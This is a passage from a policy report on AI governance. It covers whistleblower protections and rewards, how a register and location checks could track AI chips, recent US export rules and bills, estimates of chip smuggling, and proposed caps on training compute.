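Whistleblower protections don't guarantee that anyone will act on a report. LawAI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law. The EU's AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model and restrict its sale, so it can do more with a good tip than California's attorney general can.

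### From exit agreements to public resignations

The American laws grew partly out of a dispute at OpenAI. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that departing employees could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, had refused to sign even though he expected to lose about 85% of his family's net worth. Altman apologised, and OpenAI dropped the clause and told former employees that it would not cancel their shares. Few disclosures about an AI company have changed so much so quickly. It helped that Vox had documents and that OpenAI could fix the problem by deleting a clause.

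The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced AI". They argued that ordinary protections were too weak because they focus on illegal activity, and they asked for anonymous channels to company boards and regulators. *How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers* (Booth, 2025) links SB 53's protections to the concerns of employees at these companies.

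In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, that OpenAI's agreements could stop staff from reporting to regulators or collecting whistleblower rewards. Senator Grassley then wrote to Altman about the agreements, and his office cites that letter as background to the federal bill. The SEC has penalised other companies over similar contracts. In 2023 it fined the investment firm D. E. Shaw $10 million, partly because the firm had withheld deferred compensation from some departing staff until they declared that they had filed no complaints with regulators. A rule against such contracts lets a regulator act before anyone has suffered retaliation.

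Leopold Aschenbrenner's case is harder to judge. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, and he says one reason was a memo he had given board members warning that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign spies. OpenAI said his security concerns were not the reason. There is no public evidence that the memo changed the company's security. The federal bill would protect anyone who reports such weaknesses to people at the company with the power to fix them, but a court would still have to decide why OpenAI fired him.

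A whistleblower statute would probably have made little difference to the best-known resignations of 2026, because the people who resigned were criticising lawful decisions in public and gave regulators no specific breach to investigate. In February Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, left with a public letter warning that the world was "in peril". The same week Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI and, in the *New York Times*, criticised its plans to put advertising in ChatGPT. In March Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics team, resigned over the company's agreement with the Pentagon. All three drew wide attention, but OpenAI went ahead with the advertising and the agreement, and Sharma's letter led to no visible change at Anthropic.

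### Paying for information

Protection is meant to leave a whistleblower no worse off, but it often fails. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged corporate frauds in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. A reward can make reporting worth that risk.

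The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay people who report illegal exports of AI chips. The Senate passed an amended version by unanimous consent on 20 May 2026, and the bill then went to the House (wtfvote.us, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*). A House committee had approved a companion bill by 43 votes to 1 in April (Bill Sponsor). Neither bill has become law, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) does not list the Act among the chip measures that lawmakers want to attach to the annual defence bill.

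Whistleblowers would receive 10–30% of the fines that the government collects. Officials would have 60 days to open an investigation into a credible report and would update the whistleblower every 30 days, according to *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, from Senator Rounds's office. As introduced, the U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025) would also let foreigners claim rewards, which matters because much of the smuggling happens abroad. It would generally exclude compliance staff and internal auditors unless they have told the company and waited 120 days, or have grounds to think that the company is obstructing an investigation or that significant financial harm is likely.

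Export officials badly need whistleblowers' help. *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls* (Grunewald, 2025) reports that in mid-2025 one officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. The government can fine a violator up to twice the value of the transaction, so a report of a $100 million shipment could lead to a $200 million fine and a reward of $20–60 million. But if the violator is a small reseller that can pay only $1 million, the reward falls to $100,000–300,000.

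The bill copies the SEC's programme, which began in 2010 and had paid out more than $2.2 billion by mid-2025. Because the SEC also pays whistleblowers 10–30% of penalties, Grunewald calculates that they had helped secure between $7 billion and $22 billion in penalties. In one case, three people shared $83 million for exposing Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' money, which led to a $415 million settlement.

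We can't tell from those totals how much wrongdoing the programme prevented, or how many cases the SEC would have found anyway. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, estimated that the programme cut the likelihood of accounting fraud by 12–22% at exposed firms relative to others. The same law also strengthened protection for whistleblowers, so the rewards may not account for the whole reduction. In a more direct comparison, Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where they can often sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money, but only 14% elsewhere. The industries differ in other ways, but the gap is large.

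Rewards work better against chip smuggling than against dangerous research, because they are paid as a share of a fine. The engineer would earn nothing for reporting a lawful danger. Even if her company had broken SB 53, the maximum penalty of $1 million would yield at most $300,000 at the same rates, about a year of her salary. The EU does not pay whistleblowers a share of fines, though its maximum fine is large enough to fund a substantial reward. At 3% of turnover, a company with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined $600 million, and the same rates would give the whistleblower $60–180 million.

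### Leaks, false alarms and guarded conversations

Companies worry that whistleblowers will reveal trade secrets, or security details that would help a thief. SB 53 reduces this risk by keeping employees' reports out of public records and requiring officials to consider trade secrets before sharing the reports. The federal bill allows wider disclosure, since an employee could go to any member of Congress. Gitau and colleagues would also protect people who go public when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent. The companies' objection is strongest for public disclosures, because an account published to prevent a model's theft could show thieves how to steal it.

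A 2016 federal statute shields people who confidentially give officials a trade secret to report a suspected violation of law, but it does not mention dangers that break no law. The federal whistleblower bill protects only "lawful" disclosures, so a company could argue that the engineer lost her protection by handing over confidential logs. Congress could close this gap by extending the 2016 shield to every report that the bill covers.

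False alarms are common when tips can earn money. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year, more than 14,000 of them from two people. It requires whistleblowers to swear that their information is true, and the chip bill as introduced would let officials bar people who repeatedly send reports that aren't credible. Sorting tips takes staff, but a mistaken tip would not by itself stop a training run. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, the Secretary of Commerce would first have to find a catastrophic risk.

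Whistleblower protections may also discourage open discussion inside companies, which may be harder to avoid, because managers who fear a report may put less in writing or invite fewer people to safety meetings. SB 53 adds to the temptation, because giving fewer people responsibility for safety risks also leaves fewer employees who are protected if they report a danger that breaks no law. Experience in finance is somewhat reassuring. The SEC reported that more than three-quarters of the insiders it rewarded in 2021 had raised their concerns within the company, and it gives larger rewards to people who report internally first. An AI company can therefore do a good deal to keep its problems in-house by responding to the employees who raise them.

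## How would governments track AI chips?

Officials can act on a tip about smuggled chips more easily if they already know where the chips are supposed to be, but at present they mostly don't. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress says in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, has no reliable way to know where a chip ends up after its first export.

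Chips are still the easiest ingredient of frontier AI to track. A new training method can be emailed, and a stolen model fits on a few hard drives. The best chips come from a handful of designers, chiefly Nvidia, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of them, using machines that only ASML of the Netherlands sells. A large cluster is also hard to hide. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, is about as fast as the chips in the first section's example and costs roughly $30,000, so the chips alone for a cluster of 10,000 would cost $300 million. Standard servers hold eight chips and weigh about 130 kg each, so the cluster would weigh more than 160 tonnes, and it would draw over 10 megawatts. Smugglers can still move a cluster that size a few servers at a time.

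A chip register would list who holds each chip and where, and location verification would check whether the list is true. Governments could manage a register of that size, since American states register more than 280 million road vehicles, far more than the number of advanced AI chips in existence. It would be harder to keep the entries accurate, because some owners have a reason to lie.

### One chip, from factory to scrapyard

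For an H100 bound for a data centre in Malaysia, a full register would create or change its entry at six points, and officials could lose track of the chip at each one.

| Stage | What the register would record | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture in Taiwan | Serial number and public key | Someone writes the chip off as defective, then sells it |
| Testing and assembly | The server that holds the chip | The chip leaves for a test and never comes back |
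| Sale | The buyer, its ultimate owner and the delivery address | The buyer is a shell company |
| Installation | The data centre and cluster | The operator rents the chip to a barred customer |
| Resale | The new owner and site | Neither side reports the sale |
| Scrapping | Proof of destruction | The owner certifies destruction and sells the chip |

C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that studies illicit trade, mapped the ways restricted Nvidia chips reach China. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports that some went from Taiwan to Vietnam, where testing facilities provided an innocent explanation for the shipments, and that some supposedly tested chips then went on to Hong Kong. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald describes how a shell company legally imports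 chips into a country such as Malaysia, someone relabels them and ships them to China, and the company disappears.

If each chip had a 2% chance of going missing at each of the six stages, about 11% of chips would be gone by the end. *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies 11 smuggling tactics between the first purchase and the final shipment. It concludes that evasion is probably more common than people suspect, partly because the risks compound.

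The closest thing to a register in current export policy is a proposal by CNAS (2025), another think tank, that BIS require notice of every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip. This would cover sales and resales but would not reveal rentals. A register could correctly list a chip as being in Malaysia without showing that an engineer in Beijing was renting it.

### Timing a signal

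Most proposals would check a chip's location by timing a signal rather than by using GPS, because GPS signals are easy to fake and too weak to reach chips inside a data centre. A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key, as chips on a hardware allow-list would do for each other, and the landmark measures how long the signed reply takes.

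Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If a round trip between the landmark and the chip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most about 2,000 km in total, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of the landmark. The chip is usually much closer than that, because cables don't run straight and routers and the chip add delays.

Suppose the chip is meant to be in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, and a landmark is in Singapore. A reply in 2 milliseconds puts the chip within 200 km. The Chinese city of Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away, so a reply from there over fibre would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can add delay but cannot remove it, so he could make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Australia but not in Johor. Leaving a relay computer in Johor wouldn't help, because the relay would still have to forward the number to Shenzhen and wait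 for the signature.

A slow reply is much weaker evidence of where a chip is. A 30-millisecond reply could come from Shenzhen, or from Johor on a busy network, so the landmark repeats the test and keeps the fastest result. A cautious regulator would also allow for radio and satellite links, which carry signals at nearly 300 km per millisecond. At that speed, a chip that replies in 10 milliseconds could be up to about 1,500 km away. The test is also less useful near borders. Hanoi is only about 150 km from China, so even a 2-millisecond reply to a landmark there would not rule out a chip on the Chinese side.

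The method also depends on the secret key staying in the chip. If a thief extracts it, a cheap computer in Johor can answer on behalf of a chip in Shenzhen. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose recognising each chip by its physical characteristics instead. They re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests. Machines sold together could also keep checking that they can still reach one another. An engineer in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* points out that a smuggler would then have to move the whole group.

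No signal can locate a chip that is switched off in a crate, or one in a data centre deliberately kept offline. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, acknowledges that timing checks reveal little during shipping and storage. US authorities have hidden ordinary tracking devices in some risky shipments, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

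IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024) found software-only checks feasible and relatively cheap. According to Transformer, the study estimates that the firmware update would cost under $1 million and that 100 to 500 landmarks would cost about $25,000 a year each. The landmarks would total $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, and the higher figure is about the price of 400 H100s. Developers have already demonstrated the method on H100s using rented Google servers.

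### Inspections and customer checks

Unlike a signal, an inspector can open a server, read the serial number, and see whether the machine is real and running. She doesn't need to see every chip. If a site claims 10,000 chips and 5% are missing, a random sample of 100 serial numbers has a 99% chance of including at least one missing chip. If only 1% are missing, the chance falls to 63%. The main limitation is that BIS has few staff abroad to carry out inspections.

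*Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, favours a central system of timing checks, with inspections to follow up suspicious results. It rates this combination above inventory software, video inspections, and having owners mail in chips for examination. The researchers expect location verification to generate leads and raise smugglers' costs, but they think its shortcomings have had too little attention. They also recommend making one body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several changes of owner. Otherwise, a smuggler could exploit a sale in which each party assumes the other has told the government.

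Neither method shows who is using the chip, so the government depends on the cloud provider to check its customers, much as a bank must. A provider would ask who owns the customer, where its parent company is based and what it wants the chips for, and would then watch for use that didn't match the answers. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) describes rental as the easiest way around chip controls. Customer checks are the natural remedy, but a shell company that can fool a chip seller can probably fool a cloud provider too, and the provider loses revenue if it checks closely.

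### What would the Chip Security Act require?

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster led a matching bill in the House. Accounts of the act conflict. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* says it requires location verification, while Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* praises it for letting companies choose their method.

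*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main provisions of the text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism must enable reliable verification of whether the chip has been illegally diverted. The definition includes physical measures, and its first example is "periodic on-site audits or inventories". Timing checks are another option, and the Commerce Department would decide which is necessary.

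The Act would require exporters to show that their chips had not been diverted, but it would not require the chips to transmit their location. A company that already counts its chips regularly might have to change very little. An earlier draft, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), would also have accepted certificates from American companies that kept continuous control of their chips, and Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) still lists company attestations among the options. The Secretary could insist on timing checks for a little-known Malaysian firm while accepting Microsoft's inventory, or could be more lenient and accept inventories from every company.

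Rehman, who says she has no legal training, points out that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced, and an owner who knows the date can borrow servers for the day. Commerce could fix this in its regulations.

The deadlines are slow for such a fast-moving field. The 2025 bill would have required mechanisms within 180 days, but the later text allows a year. Commerce then has until two years after enactment to assess stronger mechanisms, and up to two more years to require them if it chooses. If the Act became law in December 2026, the basic mechanisms could start as late as December 2027 and the stronger ones, if required, as late as December 2030.

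One provision requires Commerce to write a rule requiring a report to BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, after a reasonable time for repairs. Under Huizenga's 2025 draft, a licence holder would have reported only credible information that something was wrong. The newer wording requires a report even without such information. This would make possible diversion harder to ignore, but it could also give BIS more reports than it can handle. If exporters checked a million chips and 1% failed to respond, BIS could receive 10,000 reports.

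Rehman points out that the committee's text also allows Commerce to record where each exported advanced chip is and who is using it. That would create a register of exported chips, but the department could decline to set it up.

On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to add the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reports. House and Senate leaders had already agreed, and the text had changed little in negotiations. Negotiators had not yet published the final version, and both chambers must pass the defence bill before the president can sign it. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, so the Act will probably become law.

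The same package includes two related measures. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as capable as Blackwell, which is one generation newer than the H100, for at least 18 months. It would also restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. The Match Act would tighten controls on chipmaking machines after a period of negotiation with allies. Both are meant to limit China's supply of chips, whereas the Chip Security Act helps enforce whatever limits exist.

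### The November rule on overseas data centres

The government has already used regulation to restrict rental. In May, BIS reminded exporters in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that they need a licence to sell advanced chips to a Chinese-headquartered company, even if the buyer is outside China. Chinese companies could still rent chips, however. An interim rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence to supply chips to any overseas data centre that the supplier knows will provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. BIS (2026) says the rule aims to stop companies from using remote access to get around the existing limits on shipments.

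"Large" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. In ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, puts this at about 800 H100s, or 200 of the best Blackwell chips. That many H100s would need about a year to reach 10^25 FLOP at the 40% utilisation assumed earlier.

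Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies to a single data centre or to several that share work as one system. The rule also covers later changes of use, so a data centre that bought chips for local customers needs permission before renting more than the limit to a Chinese company. Data centres already renting above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. A Chinese lab could apparently still rent just under the limit from each of ten unconnected data centres, though slow links between them would make it harder to train one model across all ten.

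Under the rule, BIS expects exporters to keep records of how a data centre checks its customers and their ultimate owners, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the data centre won't provide this information, the exporter must resolve the problem before shipping.

The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government considers diversion likely. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the supplier files a monthly report listing the parties and their parent companies, the destination, the product, the quantity and the date. These reports are close to a register, but they list chips by the batch, and nobody has to update them when a chip later moves.

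McGuire welcomes the rule but expects smugglers to shift to other countries. He would like Washington to know about any purchase of AI chips worth hundreds of millions of dollars, anywhere in the world. He also points out that the rule does not apply inside the United States, so a Chinese company that can no longer rent 10,000 chips in Johor may be able to rent them in Virginia.

### How many chips are smuggled?

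Estimates of total chip smuggling are large and very uncertain. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, according to A Plebe's Site's *Chip Smuggling* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports Epoch's estimate that smuggled chips provide about a third of China's AI computing power, and possibly more than half.

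A common estimate is that 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, values them at $5–7 billion. Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, reports that they would have been about 10% of China's capacity for training and 6% of its capacity for inference, or 40% and 30% on the highest estimates. These figures are extrapolated from incomplete evidence and depend heavily on assumptions about how much smuggling goes undetected.

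C4ADS instead counted only chips named in documents. It found 56 chips worth $1.7 million that Chinese research institutions bought between July 2025 and January 2026, and $13.4 million worth of chips that passed through Southeast Asian and Indian trade routes between 2022 and 2025. These totals are far smaller than the broad estimates, but they are better read as a minimum because they omit chips that smugglers declared under vague labels such as "computer parts".

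C4ADS also traced the ownership of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought $4.6 billion in hardware. That figure is not an estimate of smuggling. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) repeats a Reuters report that a former Megaspeed executive arranged at least $7.5 billion in shipments of Nvidia chips to Chinese companies. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that his company "counted every one" of the chips it deployed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. A public record of serial numbers and inspection dates would make that dispute much easier to settle.

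Court cases give firmer evidence, but about fewer chips. Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to exporting or trying to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips in about seven months. At $30,000 each, that would be about 5,300 chips. The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon* reports that the scheme used false shipping records and received more than $50 million from China. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of chips, and on 1 October a man was arrested for allegedly sending more than $300 million of servers to China with paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore. The later cases are still allegations. Together with the guilty plea, they make it hard to believe Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's 2025 statement that there was "no evidence of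 any AI chip diversion", but they don't establish how many chips have been diverted in total.

### What chipmakers object to

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia among others, called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him otherwise in technical discussions. Newsroom America quotes him recalling their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", though he says Nvidia never put it in writing.

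Nvidia's products support Foster's account. Its Fleet Intelligence software runs on a customer's servers and reports the identity, condition and location of their chips. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that the software estimates location from communication delays, the method the industry called untested. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require the software at "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips, but that Nvidia has not given a starting date for the requirement or explained how audits will confirm locations.

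That mostly refutes the argument that tracking is impossible, but it does not show that tracking works against a determined smuggler. Customers install and run Fleet Intelligence themselves. When the software was still optional, Jacobs noted in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that anyone with something to hide could decline to use it. Even now, a neocloud could install it on most of its servers and leave it off the ones it planned to sell.

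Critics object that any tracking feature gives hackers a new way in and may grow into a kill switch. China's cyber regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over claims that its H20 chips could be tracked and shut down remotely (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). Nvidia denied the claims. A timing check needs only a signed reply, which gives nobody access to the customer's data and cannot turn the chip off. Huizenga's 2025 draft specified that the law would not require kill switches. The CAIS Action Fund adds that location data would stay with companies unless they had a problem to report, although the March 2026 wording would make such reports more frequent. Firmware can still contain mistakes, so outside researchers should be able to examine the code before anyone installs it on large numbers of chips.

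Trust is a more serious problem, because technical assurances may not solve it. A government in the Gulf or Southeast Asia may not want American officials to know where its computers are, however harmless the software. If enough buyers felt that way, they might turn to Huawei or other Chinese suppliers, and the United States would lose the sales and the information about where the chips are. Transformer notes that Huawei remained well behind in quality and volume in 2025, so few buyers would have gained by switching then. That could change as Chinese chips improve.

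Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes a different criticism, that location means little without context. A chip in Singapore might be serving an American company or a training cluster with links to China. This is right about rented chips, and is a reason to check customers as well as location. Location still matters because the shell companies that Grunewald describes physically move chips.

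### Export checks and a register at home

Almost all the measures described so far are meant to keep American chips away from China, so a government that wanted to slow its own developers would need to keep different records.

| | Export rules | Register for a slowdown at home |
|---|---|---|
| Chips covered | Those sold or used abroad | All advanced AI chips, including those in the United States |
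| Main question | Has a rival obtained the chip or its use? | Who has enough chips to train above a cap? |
| Precision | Usually the country | The building and the cluster |
| Updates | On export, or when a check fails | On every sale, move and scrapping |
| Who reports | Exporters and overseas operators | Every large owner, including the frontier companies |

The largest gap is in tracking chips that stay in the United States. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three measures in the defence bill, said ahead of Huang's appearance at a Senate hearing on 3 December that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". But most of the chips that train American frontier models never leave the country, and some are never sold. Google designs its own chips and runs them in its own data centres, so a system that records exports and purchases would miss them. A domestic register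 would have to record chips at the factory or require owners to report them.

Officials enforcing a cap on training compute could use such a register to decide whom to inspect. An owner of 10,000 H100s would need about 290 days to reach 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation, and an owner of 100,000 would need about 29 days. Inspectors could visit the larger owner monthly and the smaller one perhaps twice a year, and skip universities that have only a few hundred chips. They would also have to watch for owners who split a large cluster among subsidiaries.

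But a register cannot show whether 100,000 chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. To find out, officials could use security features inside the chips, monitoring devices attached to them, or inspectors with access to the site and its staff. The first two need considerably more research before officials could rely on them against a well-funded developer that physically controls the hardware. Location checks are much closer to ready, since Nvidia already sells the software, but they too would need stronger protection for the chips' keys.

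Export rules might speed up American developers by leaving them more chips to buy. Senator Jim Banks's earlier GAIN AI Act, which Nvidia helped to remove from the 2025 defence bill, would have required sellers to offer chips to American companies before offering them to China. Someone who wants America to stay ahead of China could support such a rule and still oppose a register of American data centres, especially since the register would make a domestic cap easier to enforce.

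Any register would also have to cover the millions of chips that companies have already installed. Officials would have to ask owners to declare these chips, then check the declarations against the sales records of Nvidia and its distributors. Officials could identify the first buyer of most chips from those records, but the records would be least useful for chips that have since changed owners, which are the ones a smuggler is most likely to hold.

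## How would a cap on training compute work, and how long would it hold?

A chip register would show which owners could break a compute cap. The cap is a single number and easy to write into law, but officials have to agree on what to count, and the number starts to go out of date as soon as they choose it.

### Counting the operations

An auditor can estimate training compute in two ways. One who knows the model's design can use the rule of thumb that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of data. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters on each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. An auditor who can see only the data centre can work from the chips instead, as in the first section's example. Comparing the two results is a useful check, because if the chips ran long enough to perform ten times the declared total,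 the developer would need to explain the difference.

Deciding what to count toward the total is harder. In Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, Aguirre would count every computation that could have changed the model's output, including data preparation, fine-tuning, and the training of any larger model that produced the training material. Trial models that people looked at and discarded don't count. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* defines a training run as computation that adjusts a model's parameters. Suppose a developer uses 10^24 FLOP to train a small model on answers from a large one that took 10^26 FLOP to train. Aguirre's total is 1.01 × 10^26 FLOP, about a hundred times the draft treaty's total, which is apparently 10^24.

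Chips also handle short numbers faster than long ones. An H100 does about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and a developer could argue that each 8-bit operation should count as half. The draft treaty rules this out by using whichever total is higher.

### Triggering duties or forbidding training

The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 set compute thresholds rather than caps, so a developer that passes one takes on extra duties but can keep training. President Biden set the first such threshold, at 10^26 FLOP, in an October 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues recommend using a threshold to pick out models for closer scrutiny.

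A cap prevents a model from being built, leaving nothing to scrutinise, so mistakes in setting it do more harm than mistakes in setting a reporting threshold. If a threshold catches 20 harmless models, their developers write some unnecessary reports, whereas under a cap nobody gets to use any of the 20. A cap set too high lets through the model it was meant to stop, while officials lose some information if a threshold is too high.

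The table shows how long the 10,000-chip cluster from the first section, which does 4 × 10^18 useful FLOP/s, would take to reach each level.

| Rule | Training compute | What happens above it | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty, monitored band | 10^22 FLOP | Advance report and inspectors' approval | 42 minutes |
| Draft treaty, cap | 10^24 FLOP | Training is illegal | 2.9 days |
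| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Duties for models with systemic risk | 29 days |
| Aguirre, reporting level | 10^25 FLOP | Developer reports its totals | 29 days |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Transparency and reporting duties | 290 days |
| Aguirre, cap | 10^27 FLOP | Training is illegal | 7.9 years |

The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would also work as a cap, at 10^25 FLOP, for as long as it lasted.

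### The MIRI draft treaty

Aaron Scher and three colleagues at MIRI published the draft treaty in November 2025. They wrote it for a world in which the United States and China have both concluded that superintelligence might kill everyone, and they acknowledge that neither government is close to that view. The halt could last decades. Its rules for training depend on the size of the run:

- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train a model without asking.
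- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer hands over its code, its data and an estimate of the compute in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing, and the developer may use only methods on an approved list.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is illegal. For further training of a model that already exists, the limit is 10^23.

The authors' commentary describes the middle band as requiring "reporting but not approval", which contradicts the article it explains. Negotiators would have to resolve the contradiction, because requiring approval would let either government veto a mid-sized model in the other's country.

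Training DeepSeek-V3 took more than three times as much compute as the cap allows, and by the authors' count 50 to 100 models had exceeded the cap by mid-2025. Companies could keep running those models. A technical body could also allow larger training runs for self-driving cars, medical technology and other uses it judged safe. The authors set the cap below the frontier of the time to leave room for algorithmic progress. They point out that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made navies scrap ships they already had.

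Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to sit in a declared and monitored facility. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. Chips would count as one cluster if they share a building, exchange data at more than 25 gigabits per second, or work together on a task, so three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would qualify.

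The draft treaty sets its threshold at 16 chips partly because of how long that many would take to reach its compute limits. The calculation assumes 8-bit operations at half the chips' top speed, or about 10^15 useful FLOP/s per chip. Sixteen chips then need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. If each chip does only 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP/s, as in the first section, the times are 18 days and about five years. On either assumption, someone with an unregistered cluster could easily reach the monitored band but would need years to break the cap.

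The limit on further training is easier to break. On the authors' assumptions, a small group could download an open-weights model and use 16 chips to retrain it past the legal limit of 10^23 FLOP in about 73 days. No one has to declare a cluster that small, and the authors expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to find.

Inside the declared facilities, inspectors would check that the chips were running existing models and not training new ones. They could use cameras, measure power, heat and network traffic, and rerun some declared jobs to see whether the owner had described them honestly. Training models usually needs much faster links between chips than running them does, so inspectors might also require slow cables. If inspectors still couldn't tell what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch those chips off.

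### Higher caps, and caps built into chips

Before the MIRI draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, which Andrea Miotti worked on, had made a worldwide cap its main provision. Aguirre's proposed cap in *Keep the Future Human* is 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times higher than MIRI's. He would also limit an AI system's running speed to 10^20 FLOP/s, roughly what 100,000 H100s can do at full speed. Developers would report their totals once they reached 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s.

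Aguirre chose a cap that no model had reached at the time. Frontier training compute had been growing four to five times a year, so a cap at ten times the compute of the largest model would not slow anyone for about 18 months. He wants the cap to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, and concedes that a compute limit is unlikely to prevent dangerous AGI unless it is quite low. Under his plan, the United States would first ask companies to stay under the cap, and could withdraw the request if other countries didn't follow. Within about a year, it would require chipmakers to build in controls so that large clusters needed regular permission to keep working.

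*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) looks more closely at such controls, which it calls a pause button. In one version, offline licensing, each chip gets a budget of operations and stops or slows down when the budget runs out, until an authority issues a new licence. A chip doing 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s would use about 10^21 FLOP a month. To pause AI, the authority would stop issuing licences. The researchers think a firmware version could be ready within a year, although a skilled owner might tamper with it or forge a licence.

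A licence limits how much a chip computes but not how much of that compute goes into any one model. An owner of 1,000 chips could use a month's licences to serve customers, or put them all into one model and reach 10^24 FLOP. To enforce a cap on a model, the chips would have to attach a record of the compute used to every intermediate result and pass that record from chip to chip. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe a sealed supervisor processor that could do this, but in 2025 it was still a concept that needed several years of research.

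### How fast would a cap erode?

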